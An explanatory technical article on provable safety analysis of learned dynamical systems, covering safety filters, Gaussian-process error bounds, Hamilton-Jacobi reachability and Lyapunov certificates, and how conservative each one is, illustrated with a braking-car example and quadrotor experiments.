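# Provable safety analysis of learned dynamical systems and its conservativeness

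## What a safety analysis of a learned system claims and what caution costs

Provable safety analysis of learned dynamical systems is a branch of control engineering that aims to prove mathematically that a machine will stay within stated limits, such as staying on the road, below a certain temperature or clear of people. The machines include cars, drones and robot arms, and engineers predict their behaviour at least partly from measurements. Because a model fitted to data is never exact, the proof has to cover every behaviour consistent with the data. This is usually a much wider range than the machine would actually show, so the analysis often rules out actions that would have been safe. Engineers call such an analysis conservative. Much of the research since about 2005 has focused on reducing this conservativeness without giving up the proof.

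The dynamics of a system are the rule that gives its next state from its present state and the control input. For a car the state might be position and speed, and the input the pressure on the brakes. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, write the rule as

$$x_{t+1} = h(x_t, u_t) + g(x_t, u_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time step $t$, $u_t$ is the input, $h$ is a model from physics and $g$ is whatever that model gets wrong. Nobody knows $g$ beforehand. The designers estimate it from transitions that they measure while the system runs, and $h$ plus the estimate is the learned dynamics model. Where no usable physics exists, they can set $h$ to zero and learn the whole rule.

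### A car that has to stop

A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. A car with speed $v$ and constant deceleration $a$ stops in $v^2/2a$ metres. This car's brakes actually deliver 8 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop.

The engineer does not know that the brakes deliver 8 m/s². She can prove from her tests only that they deliver at least 5 m/s², so she must assume the car needs 40 m to stop. After more tests on the same car, she can prove 7 m/s², and the required distance falls to 28.6 m. These distances exceed the 25 m the car actually needs by 15 m and 3.6 m because she could not rule out weaker brakes. This gap between what is truly safe and what an analysis can certify as safe is the analysis's conservativeness.

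Suppose that a badly fitted statistical model gives her a lower limit of 8.5 m/s², and so a stopping distance of 23.5 m. If the car starts to brake at that distance, it reaches the obstacle still moving at nearly 5 m/s. This analysis is unsound. A sound analysis never declares an unsafe system safe, provided its assumptions hold. The limits of 5 and 7 are both valid, though 5 is wasteful, while the limit of 8.5 is false. Yet anyone who compared the stopping distances without knowing the true brakes would think 8.5 the best of the three. Similarly, a new method that seems less cautious than an old one may be unsound.

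The constraint in this example is that the car must not touch the obstacle. A car 10 m away at 20 m/s satisfies it but can no longer stop in time. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, base all later definitions on the fact that a system within its constraints now may be unable to stay within them. Safety therefore depends on the safe set, the states from which some controller can keep the system within its constraints for the whole period considered. Here it consists of every combination of gap $d$ and speed $v$ with $d \ge v^2/16$. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compute the safe set of a vehicle with five state variables (two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate) on a small race track. Slices of the set at higher speeds lie farther from the edge of the track because, as in the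 braking formula, a faster vehicle needs more room.

A proof about the future also needs the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time, over all permitted starts, disturbances and model errors. Suppose the tests are consistent with any constant deceleration from 5 to 11 m/s². After one second of braking, the car has covered between 14.5 and 17.5 m and is moving at between 9 and 15 m/s. Weaker braking leaves the car both further along and faster, so the reachable set is a line in the plane of distance and speed. For more complicated systems, nobody can compute the exact set, so analysts usually enclose it in a simple shape such as a box or an ellipsoid. A box around the line includes the combination of 14.5 m and 15 m/s, which no constant braking rate produces. Such a box is an over-approximation, a computed set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable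 set but may be larger. If the box contains no forbidden state, the car cannot be in one at that time, but if it does contain one, the analysis is inconclusive because the car may be unable to reach that state.

The analysis often becomes part of a safety filter, which lets a controller act freely and overrides it only when safety would otherwise be lost. Wang and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for intervening. In the car, the monitor compares the gap with $v^2/2a$ for the certified $a$, the fallback is full braking, and the simplest rule is to switch from the driver to the brakes when the gap gets too small. With the certified 5 m/s², the switch comes at 40 m. The real brakes then slow the car faster than the certified rate, so the gap soon looks sufficient again, the driver regains control and keeps going, and the filter brakes again. Wang and colleagues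 warn that filters that switch can chatter in this way. They describe an alternative that solves a small optimization problem at every moment to find the input closest to the driver's that still meets the safety condition, which gives a smoother correction.

### The guarantee, precisely

With a learned model, certainty is rarely on offer. Koller and colleagues state the usual substitute, which they call δ-safety. If $\mathcal X$ is the set of permitted states and $\mathcal U$ the set of permitted inputs, the controller must achieve

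$$\Pr\big[\,x_t \in \mathcal X \ \text{and}\ u_t \in \mathcal U \ \text{for every } t\,\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

In words: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the constraints hold at every time step, given the assumptions.

The probability in a δ-safe guarantee applies to the whole run. A guarantee that the constraints hold with probability 99% at each step is weaker. If the steps were independent, a run of 100 of them would be free of violations only 37% of the time. A formulation common in reinforcement learning, which Schoellig and colleagues also cover, is weaker still. It only requires the expected total of violations to stay under a budget, so it allows some violations.

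The guarantee depends just as much on its assumptions. Koller and colleagues assume that the complexity of the model error $g$ does not exceed a stated limit, that the measurement noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and that the designer already has a backup controller that keeps the system in some small safe region (for a car, slow driving in the middle of the lane). The δ accounts only for unlucky noise in the data, and the formula has no term for the chance that an assumption is false. An engineer who sets δ to one in a thousand has shown that her car crashes at most once in a thousand runs only if the assumptions are true of her car.

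### Measuring the caution

*Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set (2023)* treats conservativeness as the key metric for a safety filter and measures it mainly by the size of the filter's safe set. For the braking car, we can easily compare the area that each limit certifies with the area that is truly safe, over all gaps up to 50 m and all speeds up to 20 m/s.

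| Deceleration used | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Certified area against true safe area | Highest speed allowed at a gap of 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (true) | 25.0 m | 100% | 21.9 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 40.0 m | 88% | 17.3 m/s |
| 7 m/s² | 28.6 m | 97% | 20.5 m/s |
| 8.5 m/s² (false) | 23.5 m | 101%, including unsafe states | 22.6 m/s |

The volume ratio is the most general measure, but it depends on the range of states chosen. If the range of gaps is extended to 200 m, the limit of 5 m/s² scores 97%, though the driver gains nothing. A single ratio can also hide errors in both directions, so Wang and colleagues count them separately. A false safe is an unsafe state that the analysis certifies, and a false unsafe is a safe state that it rejects; only the second kind of error is conservativeness. Counting either kind requires knowing which states are truly safe. For their five-variable vehicle,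 they can compute this by checking, on a grid of states, whether the best possible controller could avoid failure. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so for large systems the true safe volume is usually unknown, and a published percentage is measured against some other reference.

How conservative an analysis is also depends on what it is compared with. The 2023 filter paper takes as its upper limit the largest set in which a controller can keep the system under every permitted disturbance. If the road is sometimes wet and the brakes then deliver only 5 m/s², the 40 m are not excessive by that standard, though they may seem so to someone who has seen the car only on dry days.

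Another measure is the width of the error bound on the model. If the model predicts 8 m/s², a bound of ±3 gives the limit of 5 and a bound of ±1 gives the limit of 7. Width is easy to report and requires no knowledge of the true system, but it is not proportional to what the user cares about. Here, cutting the width by two thirds removes about three quarters of the surplus distance. A wide bound on the tyres' behaviour in fast corners would add no surplus distance, since this car only drives straight.

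A filter's needless interventions are closer to what a user notices. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define a filter-inactive set, the states in which the filter leaves the original command alone. The larger this set is, the less the filter interferes. They also identify a source of interference that does not come from a poor model. Many filters check only whether a backup manoeuvre would work, not whether the original plan would. If the driver plans to steer round the obstacle into a free lane, a method named model predictive shielding checks whether the car could still stop after following the driver for one more update interval and then braking. Close to the obstacle it could not, so the filter brakes, even if its model has the 8 m/s² exactly right. Another method, gatekeeper, looks for the latest moment at which a switch to braking would still work.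 It can find that two seconds later the car will be in the free lane and able to stop there, so it lets the driver proceed. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper's filter-inactive set contains all of model predictive shielding's and may be larger.

The last measure is lost performance, which in the table is the speed allowed at a gap of 30 m. Wang and colleagues place gates along their track and count how many a filtered vehicle passes in a fixed time, over 100 trials per method. They average only over the trials without a collision, so a filter that allows many collisions may still score very well, and the count means little without the share of trials that ended safely.

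### Where the error bound comes from

The engineer must derive her ±3 and ±1 from her data. Gaussian process (GP) regression is a popular way to do this because it gives a predicted value and a predictive standard deviation at every input. The unknown function $f$ is either the whole dynamics or only the error $g$. Its input $x$ includes both state and control if the system is controlled. The data are $n$ measurements $y_i = f(x_i) + \text{noise}$, with noise variance $s^2$.

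Everything rests on the kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that tells the GP how strongly the values at two inputs are related. The customary choice, as Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, is the squared-exponential kernel

$$k(x,x') = \lambda \exp\!\big(-\|x-x'\|^2 / 2\eta\big),$$

in which $\lambda$ sets how large the function's values tend to be and $\eta$ how far the relation between neighbouring inputs extends. Let $K$ be the matrix with entries $k(x_i,x_j)$, $\mathbf k(x)$ the vector with entries $k(x_i,x)$ and $\mathbf y$ the vector of measurements. Then, with a prior mean of zero, the prediction and its variance are

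$$\mu(x) = \mathbf k(x)^{\top}(K+s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf y,$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf k(x)^{\top}(K+s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf k(x).$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights that depend on how each measured input relates to $x$. The variance is the initial uncertainty $k(x,x)$ minus the reduction due to the measurements.

To get a provable error bound, one multiplies the standard deviation by a scaling factor β:

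$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x).$$

Let $f$ be the correction to a nominal 8 m/s² at different road temperatures, with $\lambda = 1$ and, for this example, β fixed at 3. Before any test, σ is 1 everywhere, the bound is ±3, and the car needs 40 m to stop. The engineer then makes one test with noise variance 1/8 and measures a correction of zero. At that temperature the variance drops to $1 - 1/(1+\tfrac18) = \tfrac19$, so σ is 1/3, the bound is ±1, and the car needs 28.6 m. At another temperature, whose kernel value with the tested one is 0.6, σ is still 0.82, the lower limit is about 5.5 m/s², and the car needs 36 m. The bound tightens only near tested temperatures. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems (2021)* describes a similar pattern for a different kind of model, in which the filter tightens the constraints strongly at first, when data are few, and relaxes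 them as data accumulate.

Once the kernel is fixed, σ depends on where the engineer measured but not on the measured values $\mathbf y$, which do not appear in the formula for the variance. Results that contradict the kernel therefore do not widen the bound by themselves. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car on unknown terrain, whose height varies as a cosine of position and for which a stretch of measurements is missing. A regression with the right periodic functions predicts well even across the gap. A GP with well-chosen settings is less certain there, and its error band widens accordingly. With wrong settings, the GP's prediction is biased and the band can be too narrow to contain the true terrain. In the braking example, a kernel that assumes correlation across too wide a temperature range might give a mean of 9 m/s² and a bound of ±0.5 at an untested temperature,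 and hence the lower limit of 8.5.

So the bound needs an assumption that ties the kernel to the real function. The usual assumption limits the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Functions in this space are weighted sums of kernel terms, $f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i k(x,x_i)$, possibly infinitely many, and the norm is given by $\|f\|_k^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$. It measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. For example, if $\lambda=1$ and a function takes the value +1 at one input and −1 at another, the norm is at least 1.4 when the kernel treats the two inputs as unrelated. When the kernel value between them is 0.98, the norm is at least 10, because the function changes abruptly between inputs where the kernel implies almost no change. Most GP guarantees assume a known limit $B$ with $\|f\|_k \le B$. *On Uniform Error Bounds for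 Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, May 2026) still assumes a known kernel and a known $B$. The necessary β rises with $B$, among other things.

The familiar 95% interval, $\mu(x)\pm1.96\,\sigma(x)$, is a Bayesian credible interval, so it treats $f$ as a random draw from the GP, whereas the norm assumption treats $f$ as fixed. Suppose a factory makes cars whose brake curves are distributed exactly as the GP prior describes. Among the cars that would have produced these test results, 95% have a deceleration inside the interval at that temperature. But the owner of one car wants a limit on the error for her car's function, which is fixed and unknown. Under the norm assumption, only the noise is random. If she could repeat the tests many times with fresh noise, the bound would hold for her car in at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the repetitions.

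The ordinary credible interval also applies to only one input at a time. A controller visits many, so a safety proof needs a uniform bound, which holds at all inputs at once. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control (2019)* defines this as a function $\eta(x)$ with $|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\eta(x)$ for every $x$ in the region considered, possibly with probability $1-\delta$. The most common form of $\eta(x)$ is $\beta\sigma(x)$.

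Uniform bounds also exist under the Bayesian assumption that the function is a random draw from a GP, and researchers disagree about whether to prefer this assumption to a bound $B$ on the function's RKHS norm. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression (2021)* argues for random draws because assumptions about the norm are hard to interpret, users mostly guess the constants, and the space of functions with finite norm is needlessly small. On the last point, Scampicchio and colleagues recall a theorem that a function drawn from a GP lies, with probability one, outside the RKHS of the same kernel, so a typical draw has no finite norm for $B$ to limit. The argument for the norm assumption is that a manufacturer's robot arm is one fixed system, and a guarantee averaged over hypothetical arms offers little assurance to someone standing next to it. That seems right,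 but a guessed $B$ is hardly a more reliable basis for a guarantee, and Scampicchio and colleagues acknowledge that in practice β is typically chosen heuristically.

### Four sources of excess caution

Excess caution comes from the assumptions, the statistical bound, the propagation over time and the computation. Assumptions add caution when they are more pessimistic than the truth. If an engineer doubles β from 3 to 6 because she does not trust her $B$, her limit before any test is 2 m/s² and her stopping distance is 100 m. The statistical bound adds its own margin even when $B$ is exactly right, because it has to hold for every function that the assumptions allow, including the one for which the data are most misleading. In the worked example, the prediction was correct from the start, but the bound was still ±3. Propagation over time adds more when the analysis encloses the reachable set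 in a box or ellipsoid at each step. These shapes include states the system cannot reach, and the analysis computes the successors of those states too, so the excess can grow from step to step. Computation adds a further margin. If the engineer stores the safe set on a grid with cells 5 m wide, she has to reject the whole cell from 25 to 30 m because it contains some gaps shorter than the certified 28.6 m, so the car needs 30 m. These margins also increase each other, because a wider error bound produces larger sets, which simple shapes and linear approximations usually fit worse than small ones.

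## 2005 to 2017: from fixed worst-case bounds to bounds learned from data

An engineer with an inexact model can still prove safety by choosing one bound on the model's error that holds everywhere, then finding the states that stay safe under the most harmful error within that bound. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability finds these states by solving a game between the controller and the worst disturbance. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, trace the formulation they use to work published in 2005 by Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin. Over the next twelve years, researchers replaced the fixed bound with bounds computed from the system's data.

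### The game between control and disturbance

The disturbance $d$ stands for everything the model leaves out, so the state changes at the rate $\dot x = f(x,u,d)$. (The gap in front of the car is $z$ from here on.) A function $l(x)$ measures how far a state is from breaking the constraints, and is positive inside them and negative outside. For the car, $l$ can be the gap. The controller chooses $u$ to maximize the lowest value that $l$ ever reaches, while an imaginary opponent chooses $d$, within the assumed bound, to minimize it. The value function $V(x)$ is this lowest value when both play their best from state $x$. The safe set consists of the states with $V(x)\ge 0$, because from them the controller can hold the constraints against every permitted disturbance.

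*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The controller flies one and the opponent flies the other. At every instant, the opponent chooses with knowledge of the controller's choice. The analysis makes the same assumption when the disturbance is only wind, because a proof has to cover the worst possible wind for whatever the pilot does.

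Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, and its brakes might deliver anything from 5 to 11 m/s². The controller's best move is full braking, and the opponent's best reply is 5 m/s². The lowest gap is 30 m if the game lasts no time, 12.5 m if it lasts one second, 0 after two seconds, −7.5 m after three and −10 m after four. A negative gap means that the car would have had to pass through the obstacle. The car stops at four seconds, so a longer game doesn't change the lowest gap, and $V=-10$.

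A computer can do this for all states together, one time step after another:

$$V_{k+1}(x)=\min\Big\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d}\,V_k(x^{+})\Big\},\qquad V_0=l,$$

where $x^{+}$ is the state one step after $x$ under $u$ and $d$. Each pass lengthens the game by one step. As the steps shrink to zero, the rule becomes a partial differential equation, which Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, write as

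$$\min\Big\{\,l(x)-V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u}\min_{d}\,\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=l(x).$$

The first term keeps $V$ from exceeding $l$, because the minimum includes the present moment. The second term keeps $V$ constant along the path produced by the two players' best moves until the worst moment is reached. When the horizon $T$ is long enough, $V$ stops depending on $t$ inside the safe set.

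For the braking car, the solution is $V=z-v^2/10$, the safety margin left after subtracting the worst-case stopping distance from the gap. When the car brakes fully with actual deceleration $b$, $V$ changes at the rate $-v+vb/5$. If $b$ is 5, the margin stays constant. If $b$ is 8, it grows at the rate $0.6v$, which is 12 m per second at 20 m/s. This growth is why a cautious filter returns control so soon after it brakes.

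The safety filter follows from $V$. While $V(x)>0$, the driver or learning algorithm may apply any input. When $V(x)$ reaches zero, the filter applies the input that maximizes $\min_d \nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)$. Engineers call this rule least restrictive because it leaves the controller free inside the safe set. Fisac and colleagues note that at the boundary, it would be enough to apply the input nearest to the controller's choice that keeps $V$ from falling. They apply the safest input instead because it raises $V$ fastest, which is useful if the model is wrong.

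### The cost of the grid

Most systems have a value function more complicated than $z-v^2/10$, so a computer stores $V$ at the points of a grid that spans the state space. With 100 points per state variable, a system with two variables needs $10^4$ points, one with four needs $10^8$, and one with six needs $10^{12}$. At four bytes per point, the six-variable function takes up 4 terabytes. A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, so halving the spacing with three variables multiplies the computation by about 16. Memory and computing time therefore usually limit engineers to a coarse grid or a model with fewer variables than the machine has.

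Hardware has made the computation much faster but hasn't changed how it grows with the number of variables. Weekly and Bayen say earlier systems took minutes to hours per case. With 51 points per variable, their own solver takes 9 ms for three variables and 0.22 s for four on a single workstation graphics card. They write that the growth is still exponential and that their work only changes the constants. If the time and memory per point stayed the same, six variables at that resolution would take about ten minutes. Each copy of $V$ would need about 70 gigabytes, and their card has 20.

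Some larger systems split exactly into smaller ones, and Bansal and colleagues describe such decompositions for certain quadrotor models with six and ten variables. Otherwise, an engineer can treat some state variables as disturbances, which keeps the result safe but makes it more conservative. For systems above four variables, Weekly and Bayen still recommend decomposition or learned value functions.

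A grid solution is also not a strict proof. It approaches the true $V$ as the spacing shrinks, but at any finite spacing it can be too high or too low. In one four-variable pursuit problem, Weekly and Bayen's solver produced an unsafe set about 7% smaller than that of an established library on the same grids. The difference came from how each program extends $V$ beyond the edge of the grid and how strongly it smooths the solution. With these choices aligned, the sets agreed to within 0.6%. If an unsafe set were 7% too small, some unsafe states would be certified as safe, and neither program's output would show the error.

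### One number for the worst place

Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s² on dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet patch that runs from 20 m to 10 m before the obstacle. A single bound for the whole road must be 5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 40 m from 20 m/s. To stop, the car must lose $v^2/2=200$ joules of kinetic energy per kilogram, and braking removes 8 of these per dry metre and 5 per wet metre. The car therefore needs only 28.75 m, made up of 10 m of wet road and 18.75 m of dry road. The extra 11.25 m comes entirely from applying the wet-road bound to dry road.

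*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that a wide fixed bound can even leave the safe set empty. (If the engineer had allowed for an error of 8 m/s² in the car's braking, she could not have certified any moving car.) The paper credits Jeremy Gillula and Claire Tomlin with a 2012 method that started from a wide bound and narrowed it with data during operation, but says the method had no principled way to handle outliers, measurement noise or states between the measured ones.

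### Letting the bound vary with the state

Akametalu and colleagues used a GP to fill this gap. At each visited state, they subtract the rate of change that the known model predicts from the rate that they measure. What remains is a noisy measurement of the unknown part $d(x)$. The GP turns these measurements into a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ at every grid point, and the opponent in the game may then choose any disturbance in

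$$\hat D(x)=[\,\mu(x)-m\,\sigma(x),\ \mu(x)+m\,\sigma(x)\,],$$

with $m=2$ or $m=3$. A new HJ computation with this bound gives a new safe set and a new safe policy. The system flies with them, collects more data, and the cycle repeats.

The game discards the GP kernel's information about how the values of $d$ at neighbouring states are related. The opponent may choose the bottom of the interval at one state and the top at the next. A smooth model error could not vary this abruptly, so the computed safe set can be smaller than it needs to be given the data.

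The bigger danger is that a GP fitted to few data may give intervals that are too narrow. Akametalu and colleagues proved that, for any level $\alpha\ge 0$, the safe policy can keep the system inside the region where $V\ge\alpha$ as long as $\hat D(x)$ contains the true disturbance on that region's boundary, even if the bound is wrong at every other state. This holds because a system that moves continuously cannot leave a region without crossing its boundary. The car would be safe, for instance, if the brake model were right at all states with exactly 5 m to spare.

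Their filter uses this result by checking the model during operation. It continually compares the measured disturbance with the interval and computes a reliability margin, which is 1 at the centre of the interval, 0 at its edge and negative outside. When the margin drops to a threshold, the filter raises the lowest permitted level from zero to the current value of $V$. The system may then go only where $V$ is higher, until a new GP and a new HJ computation reset the level. They used a threshold of 0.1 in flight, so with an interval of ±1.5 m/s², the filter would raise the level at a measured disturbance of 1.35 m/s².

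They tested the method on a quadrotor in a room with a motion-capture system. The model had three state variables: altitude, vertical velocity and rotor speed. The quadrotor had to stay between 0.5 and 2.8 m above the floor while following a 60-second altitude trajectory designed to break these limits. In the first run, it flew with a wide fixed bound and stayed within a small safe set. The GP from that run's data produced a much larger second set, which was too optimistic. Five seconds into the second run, the measured disturbance came close to the edge of its interval, and the filter shrank the permitted region. It did so several more times, and the run ended safely. With the added data, the third set was between the first two in size.

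Another test compared the method with an ordinary HJ filter that did not check its model. Both started with a disturbance bound ten times narrower than the one in the earlier test, and the true disturbance exceeded it. The ordinary filter let the quadrotor hit the ground twice. The filter that checked its model detected the mismatch immediately and steered the quadrotor to the state with the highest $V$ on the grid. After it had collected data there and recomputed, its safe set was about as large as the cautious first set in the earlier test. The theorem did not cover this flight because the model was wrong everywhere. Akametalu and colleagues call the retreat the system's best effort given the information it had at the time.

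A filter that intervenes often also slows down learning, because the learning algorithm gets no data on the results of the commands that the filter overrides. In a simulated task, a cart had to swing up a pole without leaving a one-metre track. Akametalu and colleagues added a penalty to the learning objective that grows as $V$ approaches the permitted level. With the penalty, the algorithm learned the task faster and the filter intervened less often, but the certified set stayed the same size.

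### From a margin to a probability

In 2017, Fisac and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2014 method, made the check of the model probabilistic. Their method sets the interval at each state so that it contains the true disturbance with probability $p$, which was 95% in flight. As new measurements arrive, the method updates the GP and recomputes the probability that the old interval is right. If that probability falls below a threshold, the safe policy takes over.

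The theorem needs the interval to hold along the whole boundary of some region $V\ge\alpha$ at once, and a 95% probability at each state does not ensure this. Fisac and colleagues define this joint probability and show that a filter based on it would bound the chance of staying safe for all time. But their numerical methods could handle only about 25 points, far too few to cover the boundaries, so in their experiments they check only the probability at the present state. This check guarantees, with at least the threshold probability, that $V$ does not fall at that moment, which is a much weaker claim than the δ-safety of a whole run.

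The two settings, $p$ and the threshold, determine how cautious the system is. A $p$ close to 1 gives wide intervals and a small or empty safe set. A lower $p$ gives a larger set, but new data are more likely to cast doubt on it. If the threshold is close to $p$, small deviations from the model trigger the safe policy. If the threshold is low, the system may go further into a region where the model is wrong before the safe policy takes over.

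In their first flight experiment, the safety filter assumed an error of up to ±1.5 m/s² everywhere instead of using a learned bound. A quadrotor started in mid-air with every weight of its learning controller set to zero, so it fell until the filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The controller's reference alternated between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m. At first the filter intervened continually. After about 40 seconds the controller could climb towards its target, and after 60 it roughly followed the reference. The filter still intervened during fast descents, because with such a wide bound it could not rule out a collision.

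In the second experiment, the quadrotor started with the same bound but updated it in flight. After ten seconds of data collection, computing a GP and a new safe set took about two seconds. As in 2014, the new set was too large. The quadrotor then measured disturbances near the edge of the predicted interval, and the filter repeatedly stopped it from descending. A model based on 20 seconds of data gave a set between the first two in size, and loss of confidence in the model did not trigger the filter again. The flight path stayed inside this final set throughout, even before it had been computed, but eventually left the first, cautious set, so in this experiment the data did recover states that the fixed bound had ruled out.

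In a third experiment, a lighter quadrotor flew with a fixed bound of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the experimenters switched on a fan near the floor, a disturbance that no earlier data could have predicted. The quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it detected the discrepancy and stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight. Fisac and colleagues present one trajectory for each condition, which is enough to demonstrate the mechanism but not to estimate a crash rate. The quadrotor also moved only vertically, modeled with two state variables, while a separate controller kept it level.

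Checking the model online helps only if data that contradict it arrive in time. In the earlier car example, the model has a false lower limit of 8.5 m/s² and predicts an interval from 8.5 to 9.5. At 20 m/s and a gap of 30 m, it gives $V=6.5$ m. If the driver brakes hard here for a moment, the car measures 8 m/s², the filter takes over, and the car stops 5 m before the obstacle. But if she first brakes at a gap of 23.5 m, $V$ is already zero, and the same measurement comes too late to prevent the collision. The quadrotors had an advantage because they met the disturbance on the way down, with some height to spare.

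### A certificate checked point by point

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues define safety as the ability to return to a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright, and avoid the differential game. The states from which a given policy always brings the system back form its region of attraction. They certify such a region with a Lyapunov function $W$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If $W$ falls at every step from every state where $W\le c$, the system can never leave that region and eventually reaches the goal.

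Because the next state is uncertain, so is the next value of $W$. Let $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ be the GP's prediction of the next state under the policy and its standard deviation. A Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which a function's value can change as its input changes. If $L_W$ is that constant for $W$, the next value of $W$ is at most

$$\overline W(x)=W(\mu(x))+L_W\,\beta\,\sigma(x),$$

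provided that β is large enough. The analysis has to show that $\overline W(x)<W(x)$ throughout the region, which contains infinitely many states. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore check only the points of a grid in which every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of some point. To cover the states in between, they demand a larger decrease at each grid point:

$$\overline W(x)<W(x)-L_\Delta\,\tau,\qquad L_\Delta=L_W L_f(L_\pi+1)+L_W,$$

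where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. Between a grid point and a state $\tau$ away, $W$ itself can change by at most $L_W\tau$. The policy's input can change by $L_\pi\tau$, so the next state can change by $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$ and its value of $W$ by $L_W$ times that. The margin is the sum of the two changes. Unlike the HJ grid, this check is sound at any spacing if its constants are right, and a coarse grid merely certifies less.

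This margin can require a very fine grid. Take a system with one state variable between −1 and 1, whose next state is $x+u$, with the policy $u=-0.1x$ and $W=x^2$. Each step multiplies $x$ by 0.9, so $W$ falls by $0.19x^2$. The constants are $L_W=2$, $L_f=1$ and $L_\pi=0.1$, so $L_\Delta=4.2$. Even with a perfect model, the check succeeds only where $0.19x^2>4.2\,\tau$. At $x=1$, $\tau$ can be as large as about 0.045. At $x=0.1$, where $W$ falls by only 0.0019, $\tau$ has to be below about 0.00045. A uniform grid that fine has about 2,200 points for one variable and more than $10^{13}$ for four.

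Most of this margin is unnecessary. The actual decrease, $0.19x^2$, changes at a rate of at most 0.38, while the formula allows for 4.2. The formula allows for $W$ at the present state and $W$ at the next state changing in opposite directions. In this system they rise and fall together, so most of the change cancels, but a bound based on two separate Lipschitz constants does not account for this. However fine the grid, the decrease is smaller than the margin very close to the goal. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume that an initial policy is already safe in a small region around the goal and do not check the decrease there. They acknowledge that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables and suggest adaptive grids, which later work on neural certificates also pursued.

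The model's uncertainty also makes the check more conservative. With β at 2 and σ at 0.01, the term $L_W\beta\sigma$ adds 0.04 to the predicted value of $W$. The check can then confirm a decrease only where $|x|$ exceeds 0.46, even on an infinitely fine grid. If data reduce σ to 0.001, that threshold falls to about 0.15.

To collect such data safely, the algorithm works in a loop. It first improves the policy and finds the largest $c$ for which every grid point in the region $W\le c$ passes the check (apart from the initial safe region). It then picks the state in this region and the input for which the model is least certain, considering only pairs whose next state is certain to stay in the region. The current policy drives the system to that state and also serves as the backup. The new measurement narrows the bounds, so more grid points pass and $c$ can grow. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove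 that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an idealized version of this loop never leaves the true region of attraction. They also prove that after finitely many measurements, it certifies at least as much as a baseline method that starts from the same safe states and is given the next value of $W$ there to within a chosen accuracy ε.

They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose limited torque cannot stop it from falling once it leans too far. The prior model assumed too little mass and no friction, and the initial policy based on it was safe only in a small region. The algorithm trained a small neural network as the new policy. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably but still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum had never fallen. The network also controlled the pendulum much better than the initial policy.

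However, the test used β = 2 instead of the β from the proof, because Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical bounds too conservative. They say this value gives a high-probability guarantee at each state separately but not over the whole region at once. They also replaced the global Lipschitz constant of $W$ with local ones, which leaves the guarantee intact. In the one-variable example, local constants near $x=0.1$ would permit a grid about ten times coarser. The practical version also lacks the guarantee on how far exploration gets. The pendulum experiment is therefore good evidence that the loop works on a system with two state variables, but weak evidence that it would be practical to meet all the requirements of the full proof.

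### What data were expected to do

By 2017 researchers expected data to remove the conservativeness of safety analysis. Akametalu and colleagues took their quadrotor runs as a sign that the computed safe set would converge to the true one once the system had collected enough data. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved a theorem to that effect for their own setting. Fisac and colleagues called the relation between safety and learning reciprocal, since a system must be safe in order to learn and must learn in order to give guarantees that hold in practice. Bansal and colleagues were more reserved and still listed correct operation during learning as an unresolved problem.

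The expectation was sound for one part of the caution, the standard deviation σ. But no measurement shrinks $L_\Delta\tau$, because that margin depends on the grid and on constants fixed beforehand. More data do not correct a poor choice of $W$ either, since the certified region always has the shape of one of its level sets. Even β does not shrink with data. For a model error with RKHS norm at most $B$ and noise of size $s$, Berkenkamp and colleagues use

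$$\beta_n=B+4s\sqrt{\gamma_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\gamma_n$ measures how much the data could reveal about the function. It grows as measurements accumulate, so the error bound narrows only if σ falls faster than β rises.

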